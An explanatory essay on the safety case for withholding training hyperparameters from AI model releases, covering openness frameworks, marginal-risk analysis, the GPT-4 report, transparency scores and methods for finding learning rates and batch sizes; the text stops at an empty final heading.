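# Withholding Training Hyperparameters to Reduce the Risks of Releasing an AI Model

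## What a model release contains and where hyperparameters fit

Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses for training an AI model, such as the size of each correction during training, the number of examples used for each correction, and the number of layers in the model. Weights are the numbers the model learns during training. A developer who releases a model for download has to include the weights, because nobody can run the model without them, but can leave out many of the hyperparameters. Some developers do this to protect a commercial lead. Others argue that it makes a model that people could use to do harm more difficult to rebuild or extend, and may offer to supply the missing settings once the risks of release have been dealt with. The effect of leaving out hyperparameters depends on what else the release contains.

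### A model with two weights

A lesson for beginners, Google's *Linear regression*, builds a model small enough to check by hand. The data cover seven cars, with two figures for each: how heavy the car is, in thousands of pounds, and how many miles it drives on a gallon of fuel. A car of 3,500 pounds manages 18 miles, and a lighter one of 2,370 pounds manages 24. The model predicts mileage from heaviness with the formula

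mileage = w × heaviness + b

where w and b are the two numbers to learn. Textbooks call w the weight and b the bias, though in talk of large models "weights" usually covers both.

Training starts with w = 0 and b = 0, so the model predicts zero miles for every car. The training program squares each error and averages the squares over the seven cars. This average is the loss, and at the start it comes to 303.71. Next the program works out how the loss would change if each number rose a little. The slopes are −119.7 for w and −34.3 for b, and since both are negative, raising either number lowers the loss. The program then moves each number against its slope, by the slope times a small fraction that the developer has picked, here 0.01:

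new w = 0 − 0.01 × (−119.7) = 1.20

new b = 0 − 0.01 × (−34.3) = 0.34

These values lower the loss to 170.84, and the program repeats the procedure. After five updates, w is 3.40, b is 1.01 and the loss is 42.17. The model's predictions are still poor (about 12.9 miles per gallon for the 3,500-pound car), and a developer would normally continue training until the loss stopped falling.

The fraction 0.01 is the learning rate. The batch size, or the number of examples the program uses for one update, is seven because every update uses all seven cars. The number of steps is five. All three are hyperparameters. The data doesn't determine any of them, and Google describes the choice of 0.01 as arbitrary. Large models have far too much training data to use all of it in every update, so their developers set a batch size that covers a small slice. They often measure the length of training in epochs,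 or full passes through the data.

Even at this scale, a bad choice can ruin the result. In an interactive exercise, also from Google's *Linear regression*, the loss stabilizes in about 30 seconds with a learning rate of 0.03. At 0.000011, the loss is still falling slowly after several minutes. At 1, it swings wildly above 300 and never settles.

### Architecture and optimisation

Some hyperparameters set the model's architecture, chiefly the number of layers and their width, which is how many numbers each layer passes to the next. Anyone who has the weights can usually work these out by counting and measuring the labelled grids of numbers that make up the weights file. For example, a layer that takes in 4,096 numbers and puts out 4,096 has a grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. A few architectural choices don't affect the size of the grids, such as the number of "attention heads" into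 which a transformer, the design behind most language models, divides part of each layer. But the program that runs the model needs that number too, so a working release has to include it somewhere, typically in a small configuration file.

Optimisation hyperparameters control how training searches for good weights. They include the learning rate and its schedule (developers commonly raise the rate over the first steps and lower it later), the batch size, the number of steps, and weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero. Running the finished model doesn't require any of these settings, so a developer can release it without them.

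The car model also shows why an outsider can seldom recover the hyperparameters. The finished model consists of two numbers, 3.40 and 1.01. If the developer had halved the learning rate to 0.005 and made eleven updates instead of five, the result would have been 3.40 and 1.03. Nobody could tell with confidence from the numbers alone which run had produced them. *Classifying the classifier* (2020) describes a partial exception. Researchers trained a very large set of neural networks under different settings, then trained further classifiers to detect traces of those settings in the weights. Such classifiers can reveal something about how an unknown network was set up. But the method needs many comparison networks, so it would be hard to repeat for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

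Optimisation settings also depend on one another. Smith (2018), in *A disciplined approach to neural network hyper-parameters*, found that the best weight decay is tightly coupled to the learning rate and to momentum, the share of the previous update carried into the next. He called setting hyperparameters "a black art that requires years of experience". An outsider therefore learns less than it might seem from a learning rate without the batch size and schedule used with it, and a developer can withhold a good deal by omitting only some of the settings.

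### The parts of a release

Hyperparameters are one item among several that a developer may publish or keep:

- the weights, sometimes with checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training;
- the code that runs the model, or inference code;
- the code that trained it;
- the training data, or at least a description of the data and of the mixture of sources;
- the hyperparameters;
- the results of evaluations, and the tests behind them.

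The training recipe is everything needed to repeat the training run. It consists of the data and its mixture, the training code, and the hyperparameters with their schedule. Reproducibility is the ability of others to obtain a reported result again from what the developer has published, and it depends mostly on the recipe.

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed inventory of what a release can contain. This Linux Foundation scheme lists 17 components and sorts releases into three classes by completeness. For the lowest class, "Open Model", a developer must publish the architecture, the final weights and some documentation, including evaluation results. "Open Tooling" adds the code for training, inference and evaluation. "Open Science" adds the datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and intermediate checkpoints. Hyperparameters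 have no entry of their own. The framework mentions choosing them under training code, and lists the programs that search for good values under supporting tools. A developer can therefore reach the lowest class, and fairly call the result an open model under this scheme, without disclosing training hyperparameters such as the learning rate.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the list of approved open-source software licences, differs from the Linux Foundation on the items that developers most like to keep. Its Open Source AI Definition requires the complete training code, "including arguments and settings used", so a release without the learning rate would fail. The definition is more lenient about data, because a developer may describe data that it cannot share. That developer would not qualify for the top class of the Linux Foundation's scheme, which requires the datasets themselves.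 *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, counts 11 of the Linux Foundation's components that also appear in the Initiative's definition.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sets out seven levels of access instead of a single line between open and closed models. At the most closed level, outsiders cannot use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo. Other models can be used only through an app, or through an API, which lets other programs send requests to the developer's computers. The more open levels offer downloadable weights, then weights with data and code under a restrictive licence, and finally all of these with no restrictions on use.

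### Four combinations of weights and recipe

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer doesn't have to disclose how it was trained, because the weights work without that information. *Instella* (2025), which introduced a family of fully open language models, reports that most open-weight models come without their pretraining data, training pipelines or optimisation hyperparameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss is open-weight and has a permissive licence, but *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that the information behind its training is not open.

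Other developers publish nearly everything. *Puro-2B* (2026) calls such releases "open-recipe" and gives the Pythia and OLMo models as examples. Pythia comes with many intermediate checkpoints and the training data in its original order, and OLMo comes with data, code, checkpoints and training logs. The table below treats the weights and the recipe each as either published or withheld.

| Weights | Recipe | What an outsider can do | What the outsider cannot do |
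|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Published | Run, inspect and alter the model; check the training data; repeat the training, given enough computing power | Obtain exactly the same weights from a repeat run |
| Published | Withheld | Run, inspect and alter the model; read off its layers and width | Repeat the original training; check what the model learned from |
| Withheld | Published | Train a similar model, given enough computing power | Use the original model, unless the developer offers access |
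| Withheld | Withheld | Send requests through an app or API, if the developer offers one | Inspect the model, run it independently or repeat its training |

Even with both published, repeating the training run gives slightly different weights. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and these differences spread over a long run. *OPEN-1B* (2026) treats this as an obstacle to auditing, because an outsider who follows the exact recipe still cannot confirm that the developer's training steps were correct.

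The second row of the table is a problem for anyone worried about misuse, because a person who has the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, using their own settings. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that access to weights is the key to repurposing a model, while the lack of training code and data prevents users from rebuilding it from scratch. If they are right, withholding hyperparameters from an open-weight release leaves the published model as usable as before, and can at most slow down people who want to train a new model or continue the original training with the developer's settings.

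Real releases seldom fit the table exactly, because a developer can publish only part of a training recipe. Published cases in which a developer withheld only the hyperparameters are rare, and data, code or weights are usually missing too. This is partly because the settings are normally in the training code or in a file beside it, so a developer who publishes the code as it ran has published them too. With so few such cases, the effect of withholding hyperparameters is hard to isolate, since an outsider who fails to rebuild a model may have lacked the data rather than the learning rate.

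### Dual use and biological models

The safety argument for withholding parts of a release starts from dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tools can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A related concept is the information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. For example, Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers want controls on certain infectious-disease data, which nobody can recall once they are on the open web. The same is true of model weights and of a learning rate printed in a paper. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress the consequence for developers, who can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

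This asymmetry favours caution, but how much caution a release deserves depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that already posed by existing tools and publications. Developers also have options between publishing and withholding. In a staged release, the developer publishes a model or its details in steps, leaving time between them to watch for harm. Under managed access, the developer shares the model or its details only with people who meet set conditions, such as having a verified identity and purpose.

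Much of this argument concerns biological AI models, which learn mainly from biological data such as DNA or protein sequences. Many of them are technically language models. A language model for text learns to predict missing or following words. A protein language model does the same with amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, which biologists write as a string of letters. A genome language model does it with the four letters of DNA. To predict well, the model has to learn patterns in the sequences that occur in nature. Researchers can then use it to estimate whether a mutation is likely to damage a protein, or to write new sequences. The concern is about writing new sequences. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* gives the example of someone misusing a model to generate genomes for viruses that infect humans. The usual precaution so far is data exclusion, in this case leaving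 the genomes of certain viruses out of the training data.

Developers of biological AI models tend to share different components than developers of text models, who most often hold back data, according to White and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models, found that about 46% came with their training data and 58% with open inference code, but only about 23% with open weights. About one in five were fine-tuned versions of an existing model, so publishing one model's weights can support many later projects.

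## Why developers leave training details out

A developer who withholds training details on grounds of safety relies, openly or not, on an argument with five premises:

1. The model, or another one trained in the same way, could add to someone's ability to do serious harm.
2. The missing details are a real obstacle to anyone who wants to rebuild or extend the model.
3. The obstacle hinders people who would misuse the model more than it hinders defenders and researchers.
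4. The harm avoided outweighs the science lost.
5. The developer can publish the details later but can never recall them.

The first four premises would justify withholding hyperparameters if they were certain, but a developer has to decide before knowing how dangerous the model is or who might try to copy it. Since a published detail can't be recalled, the developer has a reason to withhold it in the meantime. Experiments can measure how much missing hyperparameters hinder copying. The other premises depend more on judgement, and all of them are open to serious objections.

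### The risk a published detail adds

Publishing a dangerous model's learning rate can add no further danger. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts a procedure from threat modelling in computer security to assess the risk added by open models, meaning large general-purpose models with widely available weights. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, and then assesses the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. After that, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk and considers how easily defenders could respond. The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions.

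Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against this procedure and found six incomplete, though they noted that an incomplete study may still be right. They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and the tuned model is much easier for a non-expert to use than Photoshop.

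Safety is a questionable reason to withhold hyperparameters when a model's weights are already public. The original settings then help a misuser only to train a new model or continue the developer's run, and both can be expensive. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that renting the processors to train Meta's Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million (3.3 million hours at $1.80 each). A group that can spend millions on processors can probably also hire an engineer who knows how to choose a learning rate. Withholding the settings would therefore mainly hinder well-funded groups with poor engineers, and even they can start from settings that other developers have published.

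Defenders of withholding can reply that this comparison reflects the risks only when it was made. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their procedure covers only known risks and cannot account for unforeseen ones. Tse and colleagues use the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 to argue that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still jailbreak a model, and that later fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards further. They therefore want developers to specify in advance which changes would trigger a new comparison. Training a small specialised model may also cost only a tiny fraction of the Llama 2 budget, so many more people could afford to use a published recipe.

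The case for withholding training details is strongest when the developer has also withheld the weights. Outsiders then have no finished model to modify, so the training recipe is their main route to an equivalent one. If the model can also do something that no available model can, publishing a detailed recipe could add real risk. The case is weak for an open-weight release, because the developer has already released the weights, which are more useful than the recipe.

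### Attackers and defenders

Publication informs both attackers and defenders, so its effect on safety depends partly on who makes better use of the information. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined this question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). A publication helps attackers more if they would not have obtained the knowledge otherwise and are able to apply it. The same is true for defenders, but the benefit to them also depends on whether publication brings more people to work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard that solution is to spread.

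These criteria tend to favour disclosing software flaws, because once a flaw is known, the vendor can write a patch and send it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that this presumption, which AI researchers had borrowed from computer security, might not carry over to AI. Many misuses of AI exploit weaknesses in people or institutions, which can't be fixed as quickly.

A learning rate fits the software pattern even less well, since knowing it doesn't reveal a flaw that anyone could fix. Withholding such settings may also hinder defenders more than misusers, which is the opposite of what is intended. Defenders and academic researchers mostly work in the open with small budgets, while a hostile state can pay for its own search for good settings and a criminal can fine-tune whatever model is available.

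Withholding only hyperparameters takes less away from defenders than withholding data or weights. Kapoor and colleagues write that weights are essential for several kinds of research on interpretability (how a model works internally), security and safety. Researchers need the training data to trace how a bias enters a model, or to check whether test questions were in the training set. Little of this work requires hyperparameters such as the learning rate.

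Some safety researchers do need the withheld settings. For example, a researcher testing whether excluding hazardous data makes a model safer would ideally train the model twice, with and without that data, and keep everything else the same. Without the original settings, the researcher can't be sure that the result applies to the developer's model. Managed access would deal with such cases. Without something like it, the claim that withholding hinders misusers more than defenders is hard to support.

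### Harm avoided and science lost

The fourth premise is a comparison of expected values. Let Δp be the amount by which withholding lowers the probability of some serious harm, H the size of that harm, and S the value of the science lost. Withholding is worthwhile when

Δp × H > S

If the harm would be 100,000 times as bad as the loss to science, withholding training details has to lower the probability of that harm by more than one in 100,000 to be worthwhile.

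Written this way, the premise looks easy to satisfy, which is a reason to distrust it. The loss to science begins on the day of publication and affects everyone who wants to build on the work. But nobody has measured Δp, so a developer who imagines a large enough harm can justify keeping almost anything secret. The marginal-risk procedure doesn't settle this either, because Kapoor and colleagues did not design it to weigh benefits against risks or to account for what is lost when a model isn't released.

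Still, requiring a measured Δp would rule out precautions against any catastrophe that had not yet happened. Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is no evidence that open-weight models are safe, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

Their argument supports precaution in general, but it doesn't show that any particular omission is a useful precaution. To show that, the developer has to explain how withholding the item would lower the probability of harm. That reduction, Δp, is roughly the chance that somebody attempts the harm with this kind of model, multiplied by the chance that the missing item decides whether the attempt succeeds. For the hyperparameters of an open-weight model, the second chance is small, however large the first may be. The developer can also reduce S by withholding less. If the danger lies in one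 stage of training, such as fine-tuning on hazardous data, the developer can omit only the settings for that stage.

### Waiting and the unilateralist's curse

The least disputed part of the argument is that publication is irreversible. This applies even more to hyperparameters than to weights, because a whole schedule fits into a few sentences.

The other half of the premise, that the developer can always publish later, is less certain. A company may have no reason to return to an old model, and the engineers who knew how it was trained may have left. By the time the developer publishes the details, the model may be obsolete and the details of little use to science. Somebody else may also publish something equivalent first, and then the delay will have slowed researchers without keeping anything from misusers.

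That last possibility is also a reason for caution. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group in which any member can alone take an action that affects everyone. All the members mean well, but each has to estimate whether the action is good, and estimates contain errors. The action happens as soon as one member thinks it worthwhile, so the most optimistic member in effect decides for the group, and that member is also the most likely to have overestimated the action's value.

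A small calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that several developers know the same training method, that it is in fact too dangerous to publish, and that each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. With n developers, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

In the example, where each developer is right nine times out of ten, the chance that the method becomes public is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg conclude that members of such a group should lean towards what the group as a whole would decide. A developer who thinks publication would be mildly beneficial but sees that better-informed peers have held back should treat their restraint as evidence against publishing.

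The calculation assumes that all the developers hold the same secret. This is only partly true of hyperparameters, because each developer's settings are specific to its own model and data, although methods for choosing them carry over to others. If only one developer has the details, the unilateralist's curse does not arise. If any one of several parties can block publication, the bias is reversed and the group will publish too rarely.

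Özcan and colleagues describe a situation close to the one in the example: one company can consider a model too dangerous for open-weight release while another freely publishes a comparable one after minimal evaluation. This confirms that the most permissive developer sets the level of openness. Withholding settings works if other developers do the same, but a developer that withholds them after a rival has published similar ones protects very little.

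### Competition, lawsuits and paperwork

Developers have other reasons to say little about training, and competition is the most obvious. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual study that scores companies on how much they disclose, reports IBM's estimate that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total. IBM spent $2 million of this on searching for hyperparameters, as much as on the final pretraining run. A rival who knew the settings might avoid part of that expense. Wan and colleagues also suggest that companies keep quiet about computing power because they have invested heavily in it and see it as a competitive advantage.

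The legal risk of disclosing training details comes mainly from data. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it under copyright, and a list of sources can help a copyright holder sue. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, settled one such case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues conclude that continuing lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. They add that reporting a model's risks could expose a company to claims from people the model has harmed. Neither concern applies to hyperparameters, because settings such as the learning rate are not under copyright.

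Documentation also takes work. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition of the Index and gave those that took part four weeks to write a report, with up to two more on request. Seven agreed. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined. One company, which the paper does not name, said its team was too busy. That is a fair excuse for leaving out an account of data sources or energy use, but a poor one for hyperparameters, which the training program has to read from a file before it can start. The exception is a long run in which engineers changed the settings by hand, because someone then has to reconstruct what they changed and when.

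Of these three reasons, only competition gives a developer much motive to withhold hyperparameters in particular. This makes it harder to assess a developer's claim that it is withholding them for safety, because a developer worried about competition would withhold them too.

### The GPT-4 technical report

The best-known case is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It describes GPT-4 as a transformer trained to predict the next piece of text, using public data and data licensed from other companies, and then fine-tuned with human feedback. OpenAI gave no further details about the architecture (including the model's size), the hardware, the computing power, how the dataset was built, the training method "or similar", citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The list does not name hyperparameters, but the architecture and training method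 cover them. OpenAI did not release the model's weights either.

The report does contain one section on training, about predicting the results of a large run from small ones. OpenAI explained that a run of GPT-4's size is too expensive to tune individually. It had therefore developed methods that behave predictably at different scales, and it fitted a curve to a series of smaller models:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

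Here L is the final loss, C is the computing power used, and a, b and c are constants. The curve, fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. The graph gives computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the method worked but not how much computing power OpenAI used. OpenAI also left out the optimisation methods behind the prediction, which another developer could have used.

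Outsiders tried to estimate what the GPT-4 report left out. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticizes the report for omitting almost all the details needed to understand the architecture, then uses published scaling results to estimate how much training data the model needed. Under one assumption about the design, GPT-4 would have needed about 28 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), but under another, 2 trillion would have been enough. That range is too wide to be of much use to anyone who wants to reproduce the model.

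In an interview published by The Verge the day after GPT-4's launch (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding details. He expected safety to matter more as models became capable of greater harm. He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to develop, and many other companies wanted to do the same. Asked whether legal liability was a reason for not disclosing the training data, he answered that data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters.

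Vincent also reported criticism from Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, who argued that people need to know what a model learned from in order to judge where it will fail. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have been trained in snow. William Falcon of Lightning AI accepted that a company has every right to keep its methods secret, but he worried about the precedent, because outside researchers would have no way to work out a correction when the model went wrong. Sutskever saw merit in the idea that wider study of models helps to develop safeguards, and pointed out that OpenAI gave some research institutions access to its systems. That access partly answers Falcon's concern but does less to answer Schmidt's, since a person can question a model at length without finding out what was in its training data.

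Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details but objected to leaving the decision to individual companies. She wanted independent third parties to have a larger part in examining a model's risks and deciding whether releasing it makes sense.

### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

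Outsiders can't read a company's motives, but they can check whether its conduct fits the reason it gives. Four questions help.

A developer who withholds a detail for safety should be able to describe, at least in outline, who might misuse it and for what. OpenAI lists risks that include disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity in the document accompanying its report. But its statement on withholding refers only to "safety implications" and doesn't connect any of these risks to the missing items.

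A developer that withholds details only for safety can still publish the harmless ones, whereas one with commercial reasons may withhold anything a competitor might find useful. OpenAI omitted even the type of hardware, and it is hard to see how knowing that would help someone misuse a model.

A developer that withholds training details over a safety concern should give some idea of what would resolve that concern, such as a completed evaluation or a new safeguard. OpenAI took roughly this approach when it released its earlier model GPT-2 in stages, but it gave no condition or date for releasing GPT-4's training details.

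In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It did not say who they would be or whether it would follow their advice.

GPT-4 therefore does poorly on three of the questions and passes the fourth only in part, which fits Sutskever's remark that competition was the bigger reason. But the questions can mislead. A developer who fears an information hazard may be right not to describe it, and would then seem to have no hazard in mind. A company with purely commercial motives could write down an impressive condition for release and never meet it. Withholding a detail keeps it from misusers equally well whether the motive is profit or safety, so the motive matters mainly for predicting what the company will do next. A company concerned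 about safety should publish once the danger has passed, while one concerned about competition will publish when the detail no longer gives it an advantage, whatever the danger.

### What language-model developers disclose now

Developers have tended to disclose fewer training details since GPT-4. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces OpenAI's practice from a long research paper for GPT-3, through the GPT-4 report, to scattered launch posts, model pages and system cards for later models. A system card describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards.

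Wan and colleagues found that transparency declined across the industry. They scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect a stricter test, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. But some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to share. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the study's web page, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

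IBM came first with 95 points, the highest score in the Index's history. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both publish their weights. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The next table shows the share of available points that seven of the models earned on five topics. "Model information" includes details such as size and architecture.

| Model | Weights | Model information | Computing power | Properties of the data | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
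|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Granite 3.3 | Published | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Published | 75% | 44% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta Llama 4 | Published | 75% | 22% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba Qwen 3 | Published | 75% | 11% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | Withheld | 25% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI o3 | Withheld | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| xAI Grok 3 | Withheld | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

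Anthropic and OpenAI report a good deal about risks and safeguards but almost nothing about how they built their models. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba do roughly the opposite. Developers clearly don't need a safety reason to keep their training methods secret, since xAI does so too and earned no points for either risks or safeguards. Anthropic's and OpenAI's secrecy could still reflect sincere concern about safety, since they also study the dangers most openly. IBM discloses nearly everything, but its model is less likely than the leading ones to raise the question of catastrophic misuse.

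According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic and Google have cited security as their reason for not disclosing certain items. Yet both companies describe how they protect their model weights from theft, which one might expect a security-minded company to keep secret. Wan and colleagues think that disclosure at this level of detail does little or no harm to security. This suggests that companies can be open even about sensitive subjects when they describe them in general terms.

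The Index is a poor measure of hyperparameter disclosure because none of its 100 short definitions mentions hyperparameters. The closest indicator is whether the developer has released code that lets others train and run the model, and only IBM earned that point. A company can therefore publish its complete learning-rate schedule and gain little in its score.

DeepSeek published training settings for DeepSeek-V3, the model on which it built R1, but not the training data. In its 2024 technical report, the company states that the learning rate rose to 0.00022 over the first 2,000 steps, stayed there for most of the run and then declined. It also gives the weight decay and the growth of the batch size from 3,072 sequences to 15,360. OpenAI described the architecture of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight release, but not the learning rate or batch size of the original training. The Allen Institute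 for AI publishes the settings of its OLMo models with the rest of the training recipe.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A public consortium in Switzerland released the weights, data and training code for a national model it trained on public supercomputers, but Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) describes this as unusual.

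DeepSeek, which competes directly with OpenAI, published the main optimisation settings of a very large model but not its data, so it evidently did not regard the settings as its most valuable secret. Their publication also affects the safety argument for withholding such details. Anyone who wants to train a large language model can now start from these settings, so another developer who withholds the settings of a similar model has to show what publishing them would add to the information already available.

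## How much difficulty missing hyperparameters add

The safety argument for withholding hyperparameters assumes that their absence is a real obstacle to rebuilding the model. Someone without the original settings has to find others that work, so the size of the obstacle depends on how much that search costs. For an ordinary language model, the search usually costs little compared with the training run. It can cost much more when a setting that works on small models fails on a large one, or when the model has an unusual design.

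### What a bad setting costs

The learning rate is the hyperparameter most likely to ruin a training run. If it is too high, the run produces no usable model, and if it is too low, the model is still learning when the data or money runs out.

A bad batch size is more likely to waste computing power than to ruin the model. The training program averages the slopes over all the examples in a batch, and with few examples the average is unreliable. Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, summarize the standard account, in which enlarging a small batch speeds up training almost in proportion, but the gain becomes negligible above a certain size. A developer who goes far beyond that size spends computing power on examples that barely improve each update.

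Small errors do little harm near the best hyperparameter values. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 1 billion parameters (weights) 120 times, each time on 100 billion tokens, varying the learning rate and batch size. The losses formed a single valley with a nearly flat floor, so a developer only has to get close to the best combination.

The search gets harder when more settings vary at once. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple tuned several optimisation settings separately for 13 types of component. Sharp "cliffs" where training diverges made random guessing very inefficient, so they used an evolutionary method, which repeatedly varies the best settings found so far.

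Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, estimated how much extra training would make up for a slightly wrong learning rate. They predicted the best learning rate for a model of 707 million parameters from runs that used less compute. They estimated that making up for the errors in these predictions would take from under 1% to 17% more compute. Even in the worst case, the loss was only 0.0066 higher than with the best learning rate, and someone who wanted a model roughly as good as the original could accept that.

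### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Developers usually look for good settings with a sweep, training many small models with different settings and keeping the combination that gives the lowest loss. But the best learning rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, demonstrates this with simple image-recognition networks. As the width of the layers grew from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten. The widest network performed very badly or diverged with the learning rate that suited the narrowest.

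This is because each number in a layer is a sum over all the numbers from the previous layer. At a width of 8,192, the sum has 32 times as many terms as at 256. If training moves every weight by the same amount in a direction that lowers the loss, the changes add up, and the sum can move about 32 times as far. A step that works for a narrow model is therefore far too big for a wide one.

Yang and Hu had proposed a remedy in 2021, the maximal update parametrisation (µP). It adjusts each layer's starting weights and learning rate to the layer's width, so that one update has about the same effect at any size. With Adam, a widely used training method, the learning rate for the middle layers is inversely proportional to width, so in the example it would be 32 times lower. The developer sets up the large model with µP, tunes a small version of it, and copies the tuned settings to the large one.

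*Tensor Programs V* tuned hyperparameters on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published results of a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the pretraining. For BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, the tuning took as much compute as one full pretraining run, so the relative saving depends on the size of the target model.

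The original method does not carry over weight decay from small models to large ones, and the rules for depth, batch size and length of training came from experiments rather than theory. Mlodozeniec and colleagues filled several of these gaps. One of their rules scales the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size means doubling the learning rate. They tuned the settings on a 50-million-parameter model and used them, without further tuning, in a run that took about 600 times as much computing power.

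A rebuilder still has to test several values of weight decay, because the published rules for setting it conflict. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) lists three rules for reducing weight decay as training grows. One bases the reduction on the amount of data, another on the width of the model, and the third on data and model size together. All three contradict experiments in which larger models did better with more weight decay.

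### A formula for the learning rate and batch size

Other researchers have skipped the theory and fitted formulas to large numbers of training runs. Li and colleagues trained 3,700 language models, using nearly a million hours of processor time at a cost of more than $1 million, and arrived at what they call Step Law:

η = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

B = 0.58 × D^(0.571)

Here η (eta) is the best peak learning rate, B is the best batch size in tokens, N is the number of parameters, excluding those that first turn tokens into numbers, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Doubling the model's size lowers the best learning rate by about 39%, while doubling the data raises it by about 24%. The best batch size depends only on the amount of training data.

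For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, Step Law gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens. Li and colleagues left this case out of the fit to test the formula, and its settings gave a loss within 0.1% of the best they found by exhaustive search. Four older formulas, including OpenAI's and DeepSeek's, came within 1%. Step Law also remained accurate when they changed the shape of the model, added Chinese text or made computer code more than half of the data.

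The formula weakens the case for withholding these two settings, because anyone who trains a similar model can now use it instead of repeating the search that Li and colleagues ran.

The formula was fitted to models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters trained on 2 to 100 billion tokens, and there is evidence that it is less accurate outside that range. Romanyukov and colleagues tried it on models of 0.25 to 2 million parameters and found that the learning rate it predicted was typically four times too high. A formula of the same form fitted their results, but with different constants. They also used simpler texts and a much smaller vocabulary than Li and colleagues, so model size may not be the only cause of the discrepancy.

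Developers can also make errors when they extrapolate upwards. Formulas of this type give a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Yang and colleagues found that the best learning rate curves above this line as models and datasets grow, so a developer who extends the line gets a value that is too low. They did better by extrapolating the "effective learning rate", which measures how far each update turns the weights in a new direction. With a search that used 13% as much compute as the full run, this method reduced the extra training needed from 17% to 1.2%.

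There is similar work on batch size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a formula that treats the number of steps and the batch size separately, whereas older formulas used only the total amount of data. The formula correctly recovers how the best batch size grows. It also covers other batch sizes, which helps a rebuilder whose processors can't handle the recommended one.

### What a search costs

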